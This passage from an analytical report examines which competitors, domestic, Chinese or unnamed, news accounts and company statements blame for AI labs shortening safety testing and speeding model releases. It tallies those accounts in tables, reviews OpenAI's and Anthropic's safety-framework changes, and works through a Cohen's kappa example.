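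| Company and period | Competitor in the public statement | Subject of the insiders' accounts | Competitor in those accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | China and Russia (Altman) | GPT-4o's short tests | Google; none in the Post |
| OpenAI, spring 2025 | China, including DeepSeek (Lehane) | o3's short tests | Probably Meta, Google and xAI |
| OpenAI, late 2025 | None in the passage quoted | GPT-5.2's earlier launch | Google, or unnamed "competitors" |
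| Anthropic, summer 2026 | China (Amodei) | The pace of development | OpenAI (Coxon); unnamed (Zarkesh) |
| OpenAI, fall 2026 | None (Pachocki) | Constant launches | None; David Robinson blamed company culture |

### Competitors in the labs' safety rules

The labs' own safety rules are a third kind of evidence, because a company writes them partly to guide its own decisions. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its rules. According to the summary in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if "another frontier AI developer" releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

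Under section 4.3 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if it first rigorously confirms that another developer has created or released such a system, and then judges that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

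The clause doesn't mention nationality, so xAI could trigger it as easily as DeepSeek. This omission is weak evidence about which competitor OpenAI had in mind, because a general rule has to cover companies that don't exist yet. The clause applies to safeguards and doesn't allow OpenAI to shorten its tests. None of the accounts of OpenAI's rushed releases includes the public announcement that the clause requires.

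According to Fortune, critics objected to this line when the new rules came out. One problem is that a lab can lower its own standards and still be more careful than its least careful competitor. If every lab adopted such a clause, one reckless release could lead them all to lower their safeguards.

The rest of the framework gives OpenAI plenty of discretion even when no competitor is involved. If automated tests stay below their warning levels, an internal advisory group can decide that no further testing is necessary. OpenAI's leaders make the final decisions. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the framework requires, encourages or only allows. Their paper's title states their conclusion: *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*.

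In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. It did so in advance, whereas OpenAI's clause takes effect only after another company has acted. Zarkesh, a former employee, attributed the change to "competitive pressures" without naming a company or country. Anthropic's own reasoning may have been different.

Both changes fit best in the category of unnamed competition. But neither OpenAI's clause nor Zarkesh's remark explains why a lab rushed a particular model, so neither adds to the count of attributed causes.

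### Why the two kinds of statement differ

The simplest explanation is that leaders and insiders were answering different questions. The White House had asked how to keep America ahead, and Cruz had asked about China by name, so leaders' replies were bound to be about China. Reporters asked insiders why GPT-4o's testers had only a week, which a plan for 2030 would not explain. If so, the same person should name different competitors in different contexts, as Altman did within the record of a single hearing. Notes from a launch meeting showing that a release date was chosen because of China would be evidence against this explanation.

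A more cynical explanation is that OpenAI cited China because doing so helped it argue against regulation. A state testing law would bind OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI alike, so OpenAI couldn't complain that the law would put it behind Google. It needed to name a competitor that the law might not reach, and China was the obvious choice. This would explain why Lehane's submission doesn't mention American rivals, even if OpenAI's executives thought about them every day.

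The best evidence for this view would be a pattern of labs bringing up China when it supports something they already want and dropping it when it doesn't. Lehane's requests on state laws and copyright fit the pattern. Amodei fits it less well, because he combined his warning about China with a call for mandatory testing. But controls on chips and distillation would also protect Anthropic's sales from cheaper Chinese models. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told people to watch what the companies pay their lobbyists to do, saying that tech companies have long paid them to do "the very opposite" of what they say in public (Curi and colleagues).

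Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, is similarly suspicious of the calls for slowing down. He argues that customers can switch chatbots so easily that each American lab has to keep spending on new models to keep its position. In his view, the labs would like to agree to stop competing, but antitrust law forbids it, and developers of Chinese open-weight models would take advantage if they did. Warnings about superintelligence might persuade the government to solve both problems.

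Doctorow is probably right about the pressure. If customers can leave overnight, a lab has reason to care whether it launches before or after Google. He is less convincing about motives, because an incentive to exaggerate a danger doesn't show that the people describing it are insincere. OpenAI canceled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests, which would be a big sacrifice to make just for a story, and Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic.

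The labs defend themselves by arguing that American leadership is itself a safety measure. Altman wrote in 2024 that AI's risks can't be minimized unless the democratic side prevails. Someone who believes this can sincerely oppose slow government approval and still care about safety. But that belief doesn't justify a one-week safety test. A lab that holds back a finished model for a month can still use it and train the next one in the meantime. The lab loses a month of sales and publicity, and in 2024 the competitors best placed to take those were American.

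Another possible explanation is that executives had China in mind and testers guessed wrong about their motives. Testers see the deadline, but executives know why they set it. Internal messages from executives would settle this, and those that have become public mostly suggest that American rivals were the concern. Google's 2023 memo was a request for a response to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's "code red" followed Gemini 3. The main exception is Altman's remark about R1, which he made in public. This explanation is therefore the weakest of the four, though few internal messages have become public.

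Both pressures may be real but work over different periods. A Google conference can set a launch date within weeks, while competition with China affects decisions about power plants, chips and data centers. Lehane noted that some transmission lines take ten years or more to build. This explanation fits well with the idea that leaders and insiders were answering different questions, and together the two explain most of the difference between their accounts. China's usefulness as a lobbying argument helps explain the rest, especially in Lehane's submission.

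However, the two periods are getting closer in length. Doctorow estimates that Chinese open-weight models are only four months behind the American frontier. If an American lab delays a release by a month, a Chinese lab has time to close a quarter of that gap before customers see the American model.

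## Counting the causes and testing the count

Across 13 releases or groups of releases, original reports blame the hurry on a domestic rival in seven cases, an internal cause in six, and a foreign rival in one. The foreign case rests on a blogger's guess. Most reasonable ways of counting still put domestic rivals ahead of foreign ones, but not ahead of internal causes.

### The cases in one table

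Each row gives one original report's account of one event. The New York Times article of April 2023 and the Fortune article by Kahn and colleagues each cover two releases, so each appears twice. Gemini 2.5 Pro and deep research are listed as fast launches because Fortune (2025) and *We're in Deep Research* explain the speed of the launches, not the late system cards.

| Event | Original account | Who speaks | Attributed cause | Strength |
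|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI products, 2022–23 (fast launch) | Grant and Metz | Reporter | Domestic rival | Stated |
| Google's AI products | The New York Times, January 2023 | Reporter | Domestic rival | Stated |
| Google's AI products | The Philadelphia Inquirer | Reporter | Domestic rival | Side by side |
| Google's AI products | Pichai, interviewed by Newton and Roose | Company spokesperson | Internal cause | Stated |
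| Bard (compressed testing) | The New York Times, April 2023 | Reporter | Domestic rival | Stated |
| Bard | Bloomberg | Reporter | Domestic rival; internal cause | Both stated |
| Bing chatbot (fast launch) | The New York Times, April 2023 | Reporter | Unnamed competition; internal cause | Both stated |
| ChatGPT (fast launch) | Roose | Reporter | Unnamed competition; internal cause | Both stated |
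| ChatGPT | Reuters | Reporter | Domestic rival | Stated |
| GPT-4o (compressed testing) | The Washington Post, reprinted in the Sun Journal | Reporter | Internal cause | Stated |
| GPT-4o | The Wall Street Journal, 2024 | Reporter | Domestic rival | Stated |
| GPT-4o | Kahn and colleagues | Reporter | Domestic rival; unnamed competition; internal cause | First stated, others side by side |
| o1 (compressed testing) | Kahn and colleagues | Reporter | Internal cause; unnamed competition | First stated, second side by side |
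| o3 (compressed testing) | The Financial Times, known through retellings | Uncertain | Domestic rival | Stated |
| o3 | METR | Insider | No cause given | None |
| GPT-5.2 (fast launch) | The Verge | Reporter | Unnamed competition; domestic rival | First stated, second side by side |
| GPT-5.2 | The Wall Street Journal, 2025 | Reporter | Domestic rival | Stated |
| Deep research (fast launch) | *We're in Deep Research* | Outside critic | Foreign rival | Side by side |
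| Gemini 2.5 Pro (fast launch) | Fortune | Outside critic | Unnamed competition | Stated |
| GPT-4.1 (missing system card) | Kahn and Nolan | Company spokesperson | No cause given | None |
| Grok 4 (late system card) | Nolan | Outside critics | No cause given | None |
| Grok 4.5 (late system card) | Park | Reporter | Domestic rival | Side by side |

Company denials don't have their own rows. The eleven departing employees are also absent, because none of them explained the timing of a particular release. Grok 4.20 is missing because it isn't clear how late its card was, and Grok 4.6 is missing because it isn't clear whether its card was late.

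Two other omissions matter more because they tilt the count toward domestic rivals. Altman's promise to bring releases forward after DeepSeek's R1 was left out because he didn't say which ones, and Llama 4 because Meta postponed it at least twice, so it hardly counts as a fast launch. Adding both would raise the count for foreign rivals from one to three. In all three cases, the source only mentions the rival alongside the release, without stating a causal link.

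### How the shares move

An account can give several causes, so the figures in each row can add up to more than the total. The third and fourth rows include everything in the rows above them except the count by event.

| What is counted | Total | Domestic rival | Foreign rival | Unnamed competition | Internal cause | No cause given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 13 | 7 (54%) | 1 (8%) | 6 (46%) | 6 (46%) | 2 (15%) |
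| Original accounts | 22 | 12 (55%) | 1 (5%) | 6 (27%) | 7 (32%) | 3 (14%) |
| Plus nine retellings of the o3 article | 31 | 17 (55%) | 5 (16%) | 8 (26%) | 7 (23%) | 3 (10%) |
| Plus six complaints about GPT-4o | 37 | 22 (59%) | 5 (14%) | 10 (27%) | 8 (22%) | 3 (8%) |

Including the retellings barely changes the domestic share but triples the foreign share. However, all four new foreign entries trace back to a single Financial Times article that probably named only American companies. One of the nine retellings, by the financial site TipRanks, makes that a little more likely, because it says the article itself blamed competition from "U.S. tech giants such as Meta Platforms (META) and Alphabet".

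The share of internal causes falls from 46% when counting events to 22% when counting articles. Internal causes turn up at many releases, but usually in one article each, while several writers repeated the story about Google's conference. Counting articles therefore gives more weight to explanations that are easy to retell.

The nine retellings all concern o3 because that story changed most as it spread. Retellings of other stories stayed closer to the original. For example, Neowin's *New report claims Google is rushing out Bard and other AI products* blames the sudden rise of ChatGPT, much as Bloomberg did. Adding such retellings would mostly repeat causes already in the table.

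Even the number of retellings is somewhat arbitrary. The count includes TechBriefly once, although it covered the story twice within three days. Its earlier article, *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), came out on the same day as ZDNET's.

Retellings can also add an event that never happened. Architecture & Governance's *Safety Versus Profits* says the Financial Times' insiders described a severe lack of safety evaluations for both o3 and GPT-4.1. But Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* dates the newspaper's story to April 10, 2025, four days before GPT-4.1 launched. The writer probably merged the testers' complaint about o3 with the later complaint about GPT-4.1's missing report. Anyone relying on *Safety Versus Profits* would wrongly count GPT-4.1 as a case of compressed testing.

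### Other reasonable rules

The next table applies other rules to the 22 original accounts.

| Rule | Total | Domestic rival | Foreign rival | Unnamed competition | Internal cause | No cause given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 22 | 12 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Stated causes only | 22 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Without late or missing system cards | 19 | 11 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Without accounts where the reporter speaks | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
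| Unnamed competition counts as domestic | 22 | 16 | 1 | – | 7 | 3 |
| Unnamed competition counts as foreign | 22 | 12 | 7 | – | 7 | 3 |

Leaving out the cases about system cards changes the count little, because it removes GPT-4.1, Grok 4 and Grok 4.5, and most accounts of those releases included no cause. Also leaving out Gemini 2.5 Pro and deep research, because people mainly complained about their missing cards, would remove the only entry that blames a foreign competitor.

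Leaving out reporters makes the biggest difference. Only seven accounts remain, and only the o3 article blames a domestic rival. It isn't certain that the testers in that article named the rivals themselves. The domestic result therefore depends on trusting reporters' summaries of what unnamed people told them.

Bloomberg's article shows how workers' claims get mixed with reporters' own. It cites 18 current and former workers for the claim that Google was racing to keep up with "the competition". Two sentences later, the reporters say in their own voice that OpenAI's chatbot sent Google scrambling. Gaurav Nemade, a former Google product manager, did speak of "OpenAI pushing Google's buttons", but he had worked on Google's chatbots only until 2020, so he counts as an outside critic.

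This rule is too strict to be the main one. Reporters who have interviewed 18 people and read internal documents are in a decent position to say which competitor worried a company, and an anonymous source can't be quoted on everything. But applying the rule shows how little of the evidence comes from identifiable people who worked on a release.

Counting unnamed competitors as foreign also narrows the gap between domestic and foreign rivals. Domestic rivals still lead by 12 accounts to 7, but the two tie at 7 events each. For most of the events, though, it is implausible that the unnamed competitors were foreign. Reuters identified Anthropic as the rival behind ChatGPT's release, and the accounts of GPT-5.2 mention Google's new model alongside the unnamed "competitors". A Chinese rival is most plausible for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it came out two months after R1.

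Thirteen of the accounts concern releases from before R1, when insiders had little reason to think of a Chinese model. Of the nine about later releases, four blame a domestic rival and one blames a foreign rival. If only stated causes count, two blame a domestic rival and none blames a foreign one. The later accounts give a fairer comparison for anyone asking about China, but there are very few of them.

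Two conclusions hold under every rule in the table. First, no original account states that a foreign rival made a lab cut its testing short. This is true even if unnamed competition counts as foreign, because all the accounts that firmly blame unnamed competition are about fast launches rather than shortened testing. Second, foreign rivals never outnumber domestic ones, though they can tie under two of the rules.

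Of the 22 accounts, 12 blame a domestic rival, but only 9 do so firmly, so the claim that most accounts blame one is too strong. If only stated causes count, rivals and internal causes are each blamed in six events, so it is also wrong to say that rivals matter more.

### Whether a second reader would agree

All these counts are reliable only if another person would sort the accounts the same way. To check this, researchers usually have two people, called coders, classify the same passages separately, then measure how often the two agree.

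In an invented example, two coders each sort 20 passages into three groups. Coder A finds 10 domestic, 2 foreign and 8 neither, while coder B finds 9, 3 and 8. They agree on 16 passages, so their observed agreement is 16/20, or 0.80.

Some of that agreement would happen by luck. If both had assigned their labels at random in those proportions, they would both have said "domestic" in 0.50 × 0.45 of cases, "foreign" in 0.10 × 0.15 and "neither" in 0.40 × 0.40. These add up to 0.40. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders used:

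kappa = (0.80 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.67

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff, whose own measure is closely related, usually asks for at least 0.80 and accepts values down to about 0.67 only for tentative conclusions. The invented coders are at that lower limit. They could tentatively say that domestic passages outnumber foreign ones, since A found 10 domestic and 2 foreign, and B found 9 and 3. They shouldn't say much about whether domestic passages outnumber those coded "neither", because the difference is one or two passages and the coders disagreed on four.

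An overall kappa can also hide poor agreement on a rare class. The totals in the example don't show whether the coders marked the same passages as blaming a foreign rival. If B's three include both of A's two, the coders agree on that question for 19 of 20 passages, chance agreement is 0.78, and kappa for the question is 0.77. If B's three include only one of A's, they agree on 17 and kappa falls to 0.32. Both cases fit the same totals and the same overall kappa of 0.67.

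The real table is worse in this respect, because it has only one foreign entry, a blogger's suspicion about deep research. If a second coder judged that suspicion too tentative to count, the two coders would still give the same answer about foreign rivals for 21 of the 22 accounts, but kappa for that question would be 0 instead of 1. With a class this rare, printing the disputed passage for readers to judge is more informative than reporting kappa.

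The classifications in the table come from a single reading, so agreement between coders (kappa) has not yet been measured. A second coder would probably question the o3 entry first, because it relies on retellings that disagree. It is also unclear who attributed the cut in testing to pressure to release models rapidly. ChainCatcher's *British media* (2025), a close summary of the Financial Times report, mentions that pressure in the same sentence as the eight sources, so the explanation could be theirs or the newspaper's.

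### What the sample leaves out

Thirteen events are too few for percentages to mean much, and the count mostly reflects two companies, OpenAI and Google. Seven of the events and 12 of the 22 accounts concern OpenAI. Of the four cases of compressed testing, three are OpenAI's and the fourth is Google's Bard. Five of the 12 accounts that blame a domestic rival describe Google's reaction to ChatGPT over a single winter.

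OpenAI may rush its tests more than other labs do, or its staff may talk to reporters more. The table doesn't show which. A lab could cut its testing just as short and never appear in the table because it has few employees, or because they are loyal or afraid to talk.

All the labs in the table are American, so the count covers foreign rivalry in only one direction. If DeepSeek or Moonshot shortened its tests to catch up with OpenAI, OpenAI would count as a foreign rival under the same rules. Also, nearly all the accounts come from American, English-language outlets, whose reporters know people at Google and OpenAI and whose readers recognize those names. Including Chinese-language reports about Chinese labs could change the foreign share considerably.

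The sample also consists of complaints. Some Google employees told Bloomberg that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Their view doesn't affect the count, which is based on the assumption that a lab hurried and records only why people think it did.

Delayed launches are missing from the sample for the same reason. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some model work in August 2026, days after Anthropic had insisted that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI paused even though it had a domestic rival that kept going and investors to impress, the two reasons that accounts of its earlier releases give for hurrying. A sample of only rushed launches can't show how often labs pause under these pressures.

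The accounts aren't fully independent either. If Fortune and The Wall Street Journal shared sources on GPT-4o, two of the three original reports would count as closer to one. Outsiders can't check, because the people who spoke to Kahn and colleagues stayed anonymous for fear of violating nondisclosure clauses.

The number of sources for a claim can also appear to grow within one publication. On October 1, 2024, Fortune cited one source familiar with the rollout for the claim that GPT-4o had nine days of testing. On October 24, Fortune (2024) cited "sources familiar with the situation" for the same figure. More people may have confirmed it by then, or a writer may have used the plural for the same single source.

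### From blame to cause

Even a large, balanced sample would measure only which competitors people blame. Google caused GPT-4o's short test only if the testers would have had longer without Google's conference. Accounts that blame Google can't establish that, however many there are, especially if their sources were guessing about the executives' motives.

People may also have learned the explanation from the press. On May 15, 2024, two days after the launch, Fortune (2024) called the launch "preemptive" and described speculation on social media about how OpenAI might upstage Google. An employee who knew only that the date was fixed could have read such coverage and, by September, sincerely told a reporter that Google was the reason. The explanation could still be right, since outsiders can guess correctly from the two dates.

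People can also overlook a competitor's role. The o3 tester quoted in Architecture & Governance blamed "more demand for it" but may have been seeing the effects of a competitor.

Internal records would help most if they had dates. If a launch plan showed that the release date changed soon after executives learned of a rival's event, the rival probably had some influence. If the date was set before they knew, that explanation would be much weaker, however many people believed it.

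Messages between executives are imperfect evidence of why a lab chose a release date, because a manager might choose the date for other reasons and then mention Google to motivate a tired team. Messages sent before the decision are therefore better evidence than announcements made after it.

Records of requests for more testing time would show who asked, how many days they wanted and what reason they were given for the refusal. Such records probably exist for GPT-4o, and the preparedness team's bookings of human evaluators would show how many days of testing the team expected.

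A log of model versions would also settle how long testing lasted. OpenAI says outside testers worked on GPT-4o in four phases, but without knowing which version each group had and when, outsiders can justify a testing window of either ten weeks or one week.

The most useful records would cover every major release at several labs, including the uneventful ones. Researchers could then check whether testing windows shrink when a rival is about to launch, whether the answer differs for American and Chinese rivals, and whether windows shrink just as much before a funding round. They could also count the cases where testers asked for more time and got it, which newspapers have little reason to report.
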